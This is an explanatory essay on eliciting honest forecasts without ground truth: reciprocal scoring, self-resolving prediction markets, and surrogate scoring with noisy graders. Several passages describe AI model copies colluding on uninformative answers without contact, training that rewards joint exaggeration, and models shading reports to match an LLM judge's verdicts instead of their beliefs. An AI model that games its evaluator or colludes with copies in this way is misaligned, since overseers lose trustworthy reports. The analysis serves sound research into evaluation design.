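Suppose a forecaster reads an article in a little-known language that raises her probability of an event from 0.1 to 0.3. She expects the other team to miss the article and give a median of 0.1, so she scores best by also reporting 0.1. Reporting 0.1 instead of 0.3 raises her expected Brier loss against the real outcome from 0.21 to 0.25, and the organizers never learn about the article.

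The remedy that Karger and colleagues propose is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The forecaster should then report almost exactly 0.3. The same calculation gives less comforting results for smaller teams and more obscure evidence, even if anyone who finds the article persuades their whole team to say 0.3:

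| Size of other team | Each member's chance of finding the article | Chance that the team finds it | Best report | Extra Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 99.5% | 0.30 | almost 0 |
| 12 | 10% | 72% | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 1% | 39% | 0.18 | 0.015 |
| 12 | 1% | 11% | 0.12 | 0.031 |
| Any | 0% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.040 |

Forecasters have an incentive to use private evidence only to the extent that they expect it to reach the other team and change its median. Assuming that each person has an independent chance of finding the evidence is optimistic, since people who search the same databases tend to miss the same things. Some evidence is also harder to find than an article, such as a scientist's judgement, built up over years in a laboratory. A reference forecaster who saw everyone's reports before answering would ease the problem. Prediction markets settled by their own last forecast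 are based on this idea.

A group settles on a shared error when its members expect each other to make it. They may all believe the error, or they may each have doubts but keep reporting 0.1 because they expect everyone else to. Either way, their losses are close to zero, so the scores don't reveal the error. Astral Codex Ten suggests this could start when good forecasters know that the panel contains many weak ones, so they predict the answer the weak forecasters will give, and everyone converges on it.

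### A test on questions with answers

In their first study, Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast ten quantities for June 30, 2021, about four weeks ahead. The quantities included COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, participants gave five percentiles, from the 5th (a value they thought had a 5% chance of being too high) to the 95th. After exclusions, 1,284 participants remained.

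The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group competed for five $100 prizes for forecasting closest to the real outcomes, as measured by what the instructions called a Brier score. Another competed for the same prizes by getting closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery for the money, with no reward for accuracy. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

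The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations of the control group's errors. Lower numbers are better, and zero is the control group's mean, which a few very large errors pulled above its median.

| Basis for the prize | People | Error of the middle forecast | Error across all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
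| Closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Closeness to outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Closeness to outcomes (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, the error of the median forecast, reciprocal scoring clearly beat the lottery (p = 0.001) and did not differ significantly from scoring against outcomes (p = 0.40). This doesn't establish that the two scoring methods are equally good. Measured by means instead of medians, reciprocal scoring improved on the lottery by 0.12, while outcome scoring improved on it by 0.18. The standard error of the difference between the two methods is about 0.07, so reciprocal scoring could still be moderately less accurate than outcome scoring.

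Outcome scoring did significantly better across all five percentiles (p = 0.03), but this measure favours narrow ranges. It adds up the squared distances between the outcome and each percentile, so a forecaster would minimize it by giving the same number five times. People in the outcome group typically gave narrower ranges than the reciprocal group on eight of the ten questions, so some of their advantage may come from that and not from better forecasting.

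The study is good evidence that people forecast better when they aim to match an expert panel than when nothing depends on accuracy. It is weaker evidence about two teams that predict each other. The researchers told participants that the superforecasters on the panel were scored on matching other superforecasters, but the panel was actually competing to match the real outcomes. An organizer can't offer that incentive when the question has no outcome. The researchers also told participants that being as accurate as possible was the best way to win, so the instructions may have caused some of the improvement that the theory attributes to the incentive.

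### Ranking pandemic policies

The second study did use two teams that predicted each other, each with a dozen highly accurate forecasters. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they estimated US COVID-19 deaths with no change in policy, then with each of eleven policies and two bundles of policies. The forecasters worked alone for the first four days, then could see their own team's forecasts and discussions.

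The teams ranked the 13 options similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be an identical order. In their combined forecasts, a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order ranked first, with a predicted reduction of more than 40,000 deaths, and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine ranked last.

This agreement shows that the method can produce stable answers, but not that they are correct. Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research, which gave it mixed support. A study of 114 European areas also found that restrictions on large gatherings did relatively little, but several analyses found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. The researchers suggest that the order in their study was stricter than those most American states adopted. Astral Codex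 Ten points out that even a perfect match would have been hard to interpret, because forecasters could have found the same leading paper and reported its results.

The forecasts of deaths with no change in policy can be checked most directly. For 2020, the median forecast was about 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000, with a 95% chance that the total would be below 300,000, but the United States had passed 300,000 by the end of September. The ranking of policies could still be right, but a group of elite forecasters with an incentive to predict other elite forecasters greatly underestimated deaths in the second year.

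Karger and colleagues also surveyed participants anonymously about whether they had been honest. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven put the average gap between their beliefs and their reports at 15%. Seven people said they had treated their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate, and three thought they had information the other team lacked. These answers suggest that some forecasters responded to the incentive to misreport.

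### Long-run forecasts of AI risk

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed using reciprocal scoring for forecasts of threats to human survival, by pairing each long-run question with a second question about what other forecasters would say. It acknowledged that agreement might reflect shared misconceptions. The Forecasting Research Institute used this pairing in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts.

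According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, forecasters gave their own probability for questions about years after 2030 and also predicted the forecasts of both groups. The reciprocal score depended on those predictions, so a forecaster with private evidence could state an unusual belief without lowering that score, but the score did not directly reward accurate beliefs.

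The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Forecasters who were better at predicting others tended to see less risk. The median was 0.088% among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores and 0.24% among the best fifth of experts, a group of only five people.

If skill at predicting other people indicates skill at predicting the future, these lower numbers deserve extra weight. Hadshar gives a good reason to doubt that it does: superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members had discussed forecasts with each other a lot. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people strongly worried about AI overestimated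 how worried others were, which lowers their reciprocal scores regardless of how dangerous AI turns out to be.

Reciprocal scoring assumes that the panel is accurate, which is also uncertain for questions about extinction. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments that earned superforecasters their reputation used questions with a likely probability between 10% and 90%, and that nobody had tested whether the same methods work for extreme risks. Squared distance is also a weak incentive at very low probabilities. Someone who believes 3% and reports 0.38% raises their expected Brier loss by only 0.0007, even though the report is about an eighth of their belief. Under the logarithmic rule, the increase is about 0.036.

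By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For example, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

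Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. The results therefore give no clear reason to prefer the low or the high estimates of extinction risk. They are also more informative about the forecasters than about reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used only for dates after 2030.

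### Copies of one AI model

A developer could fill both teams with copies of a language model. Careful work would then lead the copies to similar answers almost automatically, but their agreement would be poor evidence of accuracy. Karger and colleagues' model assumes that forecasters make independent errors, which averaging reduces. Copies have the same training and therefore make many of the same errors. If every copy forecasts 0.1 when the evidence supports 0.3, the median is 0.1 however many copies there are. Every copy then has a reciprocal scoring loss of zero, even though its error adds 0.04 to its expected Brier loss.

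When all the copies read the same material, none has private evidence to suppress, and each can predict the others' forecasts from its own beliefs. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, but so is every copy answering 0.5 to every question. Human forecasters need a contact on the other team to collude, and organizers can make this difficult by keeping team membership secret. Copies may be able to collude without any contact, because the reasoning that leads one copy to a convention is likely to lead the others to it.

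Giving the copies different articles would make their errors less alike, but it would also bring back the problem of private evidence. A person can only guess what the other team thinks, whereas a copy that finds an article supporting 0.3 may be able to predict the other copies' answer of 0.1 quite precisely by working out what it would have said without the article.

Training creates another problem if the same model makes the forecasts and supplies the reference. Every update changes both, which breaks the condition that a reporter must not influence its own reference. Training would then reinforce whatever answers the model's copies already cluster around. The developer could prevent this by using a frozen copy as the reference, but the trained model would then learn to imitate a forecaster the developer already has. It could learn more from a frozen copy with better evidence or more time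 to reason, or from a panel of people and different models whose errors overlap less.

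## Prediction markets settled by their own last forecast

Reciprocal scoring discourages forecasters from using evidence that the other team will probably miss. Forecasters would have less reason to hold back such evidence if the people supplying the reference could see their forecasts before answering. Prediction markets already work this way, because every trader sees the price set by earlier trades. In an ordinary prediction market, a contract on an event pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 0.7. The market can't settle its contracts until someone knows the outcome.

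Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a market that settles without using the outcome. It closes at a random moment, and the last forecast determines what most participants earn. If that forecast is 0.7, every contract on the event pays 70 cents.

### How the market pays forecasters

The simplest version has no contracts. Participants state probabilities directly:

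1. The organizer posts an opening forecast, such as 0.5.
2. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds any private evidence and reports a probability once.
3. After each report, the market closes with a small probability α.
4. When it closes, the organizer pays the last k forecasters a flat fee.
5. The organizer pays everyone else for how much they improved on the forecast just before theirs, as judged by the final forecast.

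If a forecaster moves the forecast from q₀ to q, and the final forecast is r, the payment is

r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

This is the logarithmic rule with r in place of the outcome. The cross-entropy between r and q is the average logarithmic loss q would have if the event's probability were r. Participants earn money by reducing it. Someone who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 earns 0.06 if the final forecast is 0.7, and loses 0.06 if it is 0.4. The organizer can multiply these numbers by any sum of money.

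Each forecaster's payment is the score of their own forecast minus the score of the previous one, so most terms cancel in the sum of the payments. If the market starts at 0.5, the total can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69) plus the flat fees, however many people take part.

Nobody knows in advance who will be last, so the final forecaster has the same reason to be honest as everyone else, because a later forecast might determine their payment. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest closing the market after each report with probability α = 1/(T + k), where T is roughly the number of forecasters the organizer wants to score. With T = 50 and k = 21, that probability is about 1.4%. The closing time varies widely, and about 26% of such markets would close within their first 21 reports, in which case everyone would receive the flat fee regardless of their forecast.

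### Hedging and pushing

Paying people to predict one later forecast does not make them honest, whether or not the later forecaster can see their report.

Suppose the later forecaster can't see the earlier forecast. Both start from a prior probability of 0.5, and each has a private piece of evidence that points to the correct answer 80% of the time. If the earlier forecaster's evidence points to "yes", they believe the probability is 0.8. They expect a 68% chance that the later forecaster also has "yes" evidence and reports 0.8, and a 32% chance that the later forecaster has "no" evidence and reports 0.2. The average of those reports is about 0.61, so the earlier forecaster does best by hedging toward the prior and reporting 0.61 instead of 0.8.

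Letting the later forecaster see the report removes this problem. If a forecaster reports honestly and later forecasters believe the report, the final forecast will on average equal the forecaster's own belief. New evidence may move the forecast up or down, but a forecaster who could predict the direction would already have adjusted their belief in that direction.

However, a visible report can also influence the reference, and the identity for scoring against a reference assumes that it doesn't. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the opening forecast is 0.5 and a forecaster's evidence should lead to either 0.49 or 0.99. The next and last forecaster has almost no evidence. If the first forecaster's true belief is 0.49, reporting it earns them almost nothing. If they report 0.99 instead, the last forecaster believes them and reports about 0.99, and they earn about 0.64. The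 payment rewards agreement near certainty much more than agreement near one half, so the first forecaster gains by pushing the final forecast toward certainty.

Later forecasters with real evidence make this lie unprofitable. The table extends the example with forecasters who believe the lie but each have an independent signal that is right 80% of the time.

| Later signals | Final forecast the liar expects | Gain from lying instead of being honest |
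|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | +0.64 |
| 1 | 0.98 | +0.59 |
| 2 | 0.95 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.89 | +0.16 |
| 4 | 0.82 | −0.16 |

The liar thinks the event will probably not happen, so they expect most later signals to pull the forecast back down. The lie is profitable only if they expect the final forecast to stay above about 0.85, and four later signals are enough to bring the expected final forecast below that. The organizer doesn't score the last k forecasters because too few people forecast after them to make lying unprofitable.

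### How many later signals are enough

The general result rests on five assumptions:

- All forecasters start from the same prior and know that they do.
- They are rational, update correctly on evidence and care only about their expected payment.
- Different signals lead to different forecasts, so others can work out a forecaster's signal from the report.
- Signals are conditionally independent: once the true answer is fixed, one forecaster's signal says nothing about another's.
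- Every forecaster's signal carries some minimum amount of information, and no signal is close to conclusive.

Let D be the gap between the final forecast that a forecaster expects after making a particular report and the forecaster's own belief. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that

|D| ≤ ¼ × ((1 − h)/h − h/(1 − h)) × (1 − d)^k

Here k is the number of later signals that reach the final forecaster, h is the smallest probability that any signal has under either answer, and d measures how informative the signals are. To calculate d, we multiply each signal's probability if the answer is yes by its probability if the answer is no, take the square root, and add up the roots for all the signals a forecaster might receive. The sum is 1 if the signals are unrelated to the answer, and it falls toward 0 as they become more revealing. The value of d is 1 minus this sum for the least informed forecaster.

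With yes-or-no signals that are right 80% of the time, h is 0.2. The sum is 2√(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8, so d is also 0.2. The bound becomes 0.9375 × 0.8^k, which first falls below 0.01 when k is 21. With signals that are right only 60% of the time, h is 0.4, d is about 0.02, and k has to be about 149. To score 50 people on average, an organizer would need about 199 participants per market, and more than half of the markets would close before anyone qualified for a score.

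The bound is conservative. With 80% signals and a current forecast of 0.5, the largest gap after 21 later signals is 0.0024, while the bound is 0.0087.

D is exactly zero for an honest report, so the bound limits how far a lie can move the final forecast. Whether lying is worthwhile also depends on how much the false report lowers the forecaster's expected score. Suppose the current forecast is 0.5 and someone with an 80% "no" signal claims to have a "yes" signal. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.2 lowers their expected score by 0.83, and with 21 later signals, influencing the final forecast can gain them at most 0.012. But small exaggerations lower the score much less than large ones. Someone whose evidence could have supported 0.70 or 0.71 loses almost nothing by reporting the wrong one, so finely graded evidence requires a larger k.

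Srinivasan and colleagues also give a formula for the k at which honesty is strictly best, which gives only six for both the 80% and the 60% signals. However, the proof treats forecasts as always lying between h and 1 − h, and market forecasts can go well beyond that range. At a current forecast of 0.0001, with six later signals, a forecaster with an 80% "no" signal expects to earn 0.00015 by claiming "yes" and 0.00004 by being honest. These amounts are tiny, but they show that no fixed k works at every forecast. For a related formula, the paper advises choosing k for a range of forecasts that excludes the extremes, which would be sensible here too.

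The shared-prior assumption may be the hardest to satisfy. Lehmann points to published datasets in which respondents often have very different priors. If priors differ, a report of 0.6 could come from a sceptic with strong evidence for the event or from an enthusiast with evidence against it. Later forecasters then can't tell which way to update.

### AI forecasters with the same evidence

An organizer could recruit 149 AI forecasters, but k is the number of independent signals, not forecasters. If 21 language models fall into three groups, and the models within each group have learned the same things and make the same mistakes, the final forecaster sees at most three independent signals. With 80% signals, the bound is then 0.48 instead of 0.0087. Real models are not so neatly grouped, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured strongly correlated errors among models from three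 companies, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that extra forecasts from similar models add little to an average.

Shared evidence can also make the final forecast overconfident. Suppose five copies of a model read the same article, which justifies moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8. If each copy treats its own reading as new evidence, the forecast goes from 0.8 to 0.94, 0.98, 0.996 and 0.999. The payments encourage this double counting. If the market closes at 0.999 and the organizer scores the second copy, that copy earns about 0.16 for moving the forecast from 0.8 to 0.94, although it had no new evidence.

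Training one model to play every forecaster and rewarding it for the total payment would be even worse. Copies that honestly agree on 0.7 earn about 0.08 between them, but they could earn nearly 0.69 by saying "almost certain" to every question. The theorem rules out profitable lies by one forecaster acting alone, but these copies share the same weights, so training can change all their forecasts at once.

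### Manipulating the final forecast

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets*, Peter McCluskey (2024) considers traders who want to move the price for their own reasons. McCluskey had criticized an earlier proposal to settle markets at their own price, because a manipulator could push the price anywhere and nobody would have a reliable incentive to push it back.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.2 and a manipulator moves the forecast from 0.2 to 0.8. Under the payment formula, the manipulator expects to lose 0.83 in a market settled by the outcome, and anyone who moves the forecast back expects to gain 0.83. In a market settled by its own last forecast, if that forecast is 0.8, the manipulator gains 0.83 and anyone who moved the forecast back loses 0.83.

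McCluskey regards random closing as an important improvement. If M of the N traders push in the same direction, the chance that one of them trades last is M/N, so a manipulator who faces many honest traders would have to pay a lot for a good chance of success. This calculation leaves out the effect of earlier manipulators, whose false reports later forecasters treat as evidence. Suppose 20 honest forecasters have signals that are 60% accurate about an event that will not happen. With a typical mix of 12 "no" signals and 8 "yes" signals, they bring the forecast from 0.5 down to 0.16. Five manipulators who claim "yes" signals raise it to 0.60, even if none of them is last. If the signals were 80% accurate, the forecast would stay very close to zero despite the same five manipulators.

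Srinivasan and colleagues offer two defences, although their proof covers only people who care about the payment. The first is to average several final forecasts, which they recommend mainly as protection against uninformed traders. If four people report 0.2 and a manipulator reports 1, the average is 0.36. The second is to place k trusted forecasters at the end of the market, which gives everyone before them good reason to expect an honest reference. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, object to a similar proposal that settles a market by a separate market of experts. They argue that an organizer who already knows who the experts are has less need for a market, since markets are useful partly because they reveal who is well informed.

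*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls the last trader "extremely powerful" and predicts that the design will be difficult to run with open entry. The final forecaster must know k more things than the people whose payments depend on the final forecast. With open entry, someone who opens 21 accounts can add 21 forecasts to the market but only one person's evidence.

Even ordinary prediction markets recover slowly from manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, shifted prices in 817 markets by making random trades, then tracked the markets hourly. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more trading volume or an outside source of probability estimates. Questions that nobody can verify will often lack such a source.

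McCluskey is still unsure whether honest traders would take part. McCluskey finds it reasonable to assume they would if there is even a very small chance that the truth will settle the market, but less reasonable if traders know that only the last forecast counts. The design also needs questions on which later traders will know more than earlier ones. McCluskey's example is a market in the spring of 2020 on whether a social media site should suppress claims that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Later evidence did not settle that question, but it would have made later forecasts better informed. McCluskey also says that a market on whether AI will destroy humanity would be biased against scenarios in which AI does so before anyone learns anything new, because no better-informed forecast would follow.

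### An experiment with urns

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams ran a small experiment in July 2017 to test whether people trade differently when a market settles itself. They suspected people would not, because the Schelling point is to take the question at face value.

The experiment had six participants, four students in Canterbury and two professionals in Melbourne. In each of ten rounds, the researchers randomly assigned three people to an ordinary market and three to a self-resolving one. Both groups bet on the chance of drawing a black ball from the same virtual urn. Participants received five random draws, one per minute, and the markets closed at an unannounced time between 60 and 120 seconds after the last draw. The ordinary market paid traders for moving the price toward the true share of black balls, and the self-resolving market paid them for moving it toward the closing price. Each person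 started with £10 and could gain or lose money.

The two kinds of market behaved similarly. Prices were equally volatile, and in nine of the ten rounds the two markets' closing prices were within 18 percentage points of each other. The average squared error of the closing price was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones.

Most of that difference came from round 9, when the urn held 28% black balls. The self-resolving market closed at 24% and the ordinary market at 72%. Without that round, the average errors are 0.013 and 0.014. The ordinary market was closer to the truth in six of the ten rounds. The experiment gives no good reason to think that self-resolving markets are more accurate, but it does show that they can be accurate when nobody is trying to distort them.

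Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect real differences. In interviews afterwards, four of the six participants clearly understood how the two payment schemes differed. One of them traded the same way in both because there seemed to be nothing else to go on. The instructions may have encouraged this by describing the closing price as the market's judgement of the probability. The researchers did not test manipulation, and they scored everyone against the closing price, without a flat fee for the last traders. The result is evidence for random closing in general, but not for Srinivasan and colleagues' later design.

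In a 2020 follow-up, also called *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij found that prices correlated more closely between paired markets than between randomly matched ones, and that the two kinds of market were about equally accurate on average. Lehmann's review also covers a 2012 comparison in which self-resolving designs did slightly worse than an ordinary market.

### An honest equilibrium and how to reach it

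Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium. If all the other forecasters report honestly and trust each other's reports, nobody can do better by lying. The proof does not guarantee that participants will reach this equilibrium. In an ordinary market, an informed trader who holds a contract until the outcome arrives gets paid even if everyone else was wrong, but in a self-resolving market the trader needs the last forecaster to agree.

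Reporting 0.5 on every question is an uninformative equilibrium, as it is under reciprocal scoring. If a newcomer whose evidence supports 0.8 moves the forecast to 0.8, the next person moves it back to 0.5, where the market closes. The newcomer loses 0.22 and the next person gains the same amount.

The design does make this equilibrium unattractive. If everyone repeats the opening forecast, nobody improves on it, so all the scored forecasters earn zero, whereas honest forecasters expect to earn something. In the peer-prediction example with product ratings, by contrast, raters earned more by always saying "good" than by being honest. This difference may matter in practice, since Lehmann describes a repeated peer-prediction experiment in which participants quickly settled on false reports that paid better, while people on a fixed wage were more honest.

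Other dishonest equilibria pay at least as well as honesty. If everyone swaps "yes" and "no", the payments are the same as for honest reports, but Srinivasan and colleagues consider it very unlikely that people would coordinate on this. A more serious problem appears if the organizer scores each forecast against the one a fixed, even number of places later, so that people don't have to wait for the market to close. Forecasters could then alternate between 0 and 1. Each forecast would reverse the previous one and match the one it is scored against, and the formula would pay an infinite amount. Scoring everyone against the same final forecast prevents this.

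*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a simpler market for groups of experts. Everyone gets the same amount of play money, and a random draw settles the market, with "yes" winning with a probability equal to the final price. On average a contract then pays the final price, as in the design of Srinivasan and colleagues, but individual payments vary more. The paper argues that it is easy to get participants to share their evidence in a chat and trade as if the truth would settle the market. It supports this claim with an argument based on data from a conventional prediction market, which it describes as not fully formalized.

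*Evidence Markets* (2026) considers markets that are settled partly by the traders' own evidence, on questions such as which AI model is better at a given task. It points out that traders can then hold many beliefs about how the market will settle, each consistent with the evidence they plan to submit.

Srinivasan and colleagues say experiments are the most important next step. A useful experiment would run their full design, with flat fees for the last k forecasters, on questions whose outcomes later become known. It could offer some participants a bonus for pushing the forecast in a chosen direction, then measure how much less accurate the market is than one settled by the outcome.

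## Correcting scores for a grader's known error rates

Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets compare forecasts with other forecasts. Often an evaluator instead has yes-or-no verdicts from a grader that is sometimes wrong, such as a person deciding whether a proof is valid or a language model deciding whether another model's answer is correct. If the evaluator treats these verdicts as the truth, reporters gain by predicting the verdicts rather than reporting what they believe. An evaluator who knows how often the grader errs in each direction can correct the scores to remove that incentive, without learning which verdicts are wrong.

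Let e1 be the chance that the grader says 0 when the truth is 1, and e0 the chance that the grader says 1 when the truth is 0. Suppose a judge has e1 = 0.2 and e0 = 0.1, and a model believes with probability 0.9 that its answer is correct. The model should expect the judge to say "correct" with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

Under the Brier rule, the model therefore scores best by reporting 0.73. That raises its expected loss against the truth by 0.17², or about 0.029. For any belief p, the best-scoring report is e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)p, so a model whose belief is 0.1 scores best by reporting 0.17.

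### Deriving the corrected scores

Machine-learning researchers had developed a solution to the same problem when they trained classifiers on mislabelled examples. Liu and Chen adapted that solution to forecasts in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (2018). Liu, Wang and Chen developed it further and tested it on more data in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2022).

Take any strictly proper rule, and let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the scores it gives to a report q when the truth is 1 and when it is 0. The evaluator needs a score G1 to give when the grader says 1 and a score G0 to give when the grader says 0. Whatever the truth is, these should average out to the score the report deserves:

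(1 − e1)G1 + e1G0 = S(q, 1)

e0G1 + (1 − e0)G0 = S(q, 0)

To find G1, multiply the first equation by (1 − e0) and the second by e1, then subtract. G0 cancels, and the number multiplying G1 simplifies to 1 − e0 − e1. The same steps with the roles reversed give G0:

G1 = [(1 − e0)S(q, 1) − e1S(q, 0)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

G0 = [(1 − e1)S(q, 0) − e0S(q, 1)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

For example, a report of 0.9 should receive a Brier loss of 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. With the judge above, the corrected loss is −0.219 after a verdict of "correct" and 0.924 after a verdict of "wrong". If the answer is correct, the corrected loss averages 0.8 × (−0.219) + 0.2 × 0.924, or 0.01. If it is wrong, the average is 0.1 × (−0.219) + 0.9 × 0.924, or 0.81. The negative loss offsets the high loss given when the judge rejects a correct answer.

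The expected corrected score equals the true score for every report, so reporting 0.9 is again the model's best choice. Over enough questions, the corrected scores also rank reporters correctly. For the Brier rule, the correction has the same effect on incentives as replacing each grade z with (z − e0)/(1 − e0 − e1), which here turns 1 into 1.29 and 0 into −0.14. These rescaled grades average p, so they are an unbiased proxy in the sense of Witkowski and colleagues.

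If e0 and e1 add up to 1, the grader returns 1 equally often whatever the true answer is, and no correction can help. If they add up to more than 1, the formula still works because it reverses the grades. The method also works for questions with more than two answers. For example, if a grader picks the right one of three options half the time and each wrong one a quarter of the time, the corrected score is three times the score for the option the grader picked, minus the scores for the other two.

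### Noise and wrong error rates

Dividing by 1 − e0 − e1 widens the gap between the scores for the two grades. For a report of 0.9, the true loss differs by 0.80 between the two outcomes, while the corrected loss differs by 0.80/0.7, or 1.14. Liu and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as

m(1 − m)(S(q, 1) − S(q, 0))² / (1 − e0 − e1)²

where m is the chance that the grade is 1. In the example this is 0.257, compared with 0.058 for a score based on the true outcome. If all the questions were like this one, an evaluator would need about 4.5 times as many of them to get an equally precise average.

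The correction also depends on having the right error rates. The table shows the effect on a model with a belief of 0.9 when the evaluator assumes error rates other than the judge's true rates of e1 = 0.2 and e0 = 0.1.

| Assumed e1 | Assumed e0 | Best report | Extra Brier loss | Gap between grades multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.029 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.013 | 1.25 |
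| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 1.67 |

A partial correction is better than none here. Overestimating the errors pushes the model into false certainty and adds noise as well.

### Estimating the rates from agreement

An evaluator can measure a grader's error rates by finding the true answers to some of the questions. Liu and colleagues showed that an evaluator can also estimate the error rates from the reports alone, if at least three people answer each question.

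Their grader is another reporter, chosen at random. They turn that person's forecast into a grade by flipping a weighted coin, so a forecast of 0.7 becomes a 1 with probability 0.7. Across all the questions, they then count how often one randomly chosen peer's grade is 1, how often two peers' grades are both 1, and how often three are. If b is the base rate, meaning the share of questions whose true answer is 1, these frequencies should be

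- one peer: b(1 − e1) + (1 − b)e0
- two peers: b(1 − e1)² + (1 − b)e0²
- three peers: b(1 − e1)³ + (1 − b)e0³

That gives three equations for three unknowns. For example, if the frequencies are 52%, 38.8% and 30.76%, one solution is e1 = 0.2, e0 = 0.1 and a base rate of 0.6. Liu and colleagues proved that agreement among four or more peers adds no information.

However, e1 = 0.9, e0 = 0.8 and a base rate of 0.4 fit the same frequencies exactly. In this second solution, every true answer is the opposite of that in the first, and the peers are usually wrong. No amount of data on agreement can distinguish the two solutions, so the evaluator must know whether the base rate is above or below one half. An evaluator who picks the wrong solution reverses every grade, and a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 then does best by reporting 0.1.

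Liu and colleagues think this fact is usually easy to obtain, and give the example of knowing whether most studies in a set would replicate. But *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) reports success rates between 39% and 62% for earlier large replication projects in the social and behavioural sciences, so a sensible evaluator could easily guess wrong. Liu and Chen suggest adding questions with known answers to shift the balance. An evaluator could also assume that the reporters do better than chance, but would then have no protection against a crowd that reversed its answers.

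The coin flips add a lot of noise when peers are cautious. Suppose every peer reports 0.7 when the truth is 1 and 0.3 when it is 0. Their forecasts identify the answer perfectly, but the coin makes both error rates 0.3, and scoring a forecaster who believes 0.9 takes about 16 times as many questions as scoring against the truth. An evaluator could avoid this by using the peers' average forecast in the correction instead of the coin's result. The expected score stays the same because the corrected score is linear in the grade, and in this example the noise from the coin disappears.

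### What "uniform dominant strategy" means

Honesty is only an equilibrium in the self-resolving market. Surrogate scoring has a stronger guarantee, which Liu and Chen call truthfulness in a uniform dominant strategy. "Dominant" means that no other way of reporting has a better expected score than honest reporting, whatever the other reporters do. "Uniform" means that the guarantee assumes each reporter uses the same rule for turning beliefs into reports on every question.

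An honest forecaster still gets the score they deserve even if all the other reporters reverse their forecasts, saying 0.2 when they believe 0.8. The others' error rates become very high, but the evaluator can detect this from the pattern of agreement and the base rate, and the correction turns their grades the right way round. If everyone else says "yes" to everything, then e0 is 1 and e1 is 0. Because these add up to 1, the evaluator gives everyone a score of zero, so a forecaster loses nothing by being honest, unlike in the product-rating example.

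The full result assumes unlimited questions and reporters. Liu and colleagues proved that honesty is still strictly best with finite numbers if there are enough questions and people and forecasters must round their reports, for instance to two decimal places. Weak graders make this guarantee harder to achieve because the bound on the error in the final score is proportional to the error in the estimated rates divided by (1 − e0 − e1)². To prevent enormous scores, the evaluator gives a score of zero when the estimate of 1 − e0 − e1 is close to zero.

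Reporters can defeat the scheme by coordinating on something other than the truth. Suppose they agree to say "yes" to every question longer than ten words and "no" to the rest, and most of the questions are long. Their answers always match, so the evaluator estimates that they never make mistakes and rewards anyone who follows the convention. Liu and colleagues accept that if reporters can coordinate in this way, no mechanism can elicit honest reports without the ground truth.

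### Shared errors and uneven questions

People can also share mistakes without coordinating. Many Americans believe that Chicago is the capital of Illinois, so asking three of them does not give three independent opinions. The estimation method requires conditional independence, and when that assumption fails, shared errors can raise the graders' estimated accuracy.

In the next table, each peer still has e1 = 0.2 and e0 = 0.1, and the base rate is 0.6. On some questions, all the peers copy their answer from the same source, which is wrong as often as they are. The last column gives the best report for a forecaster who believes 0.9 and has not seen the source.

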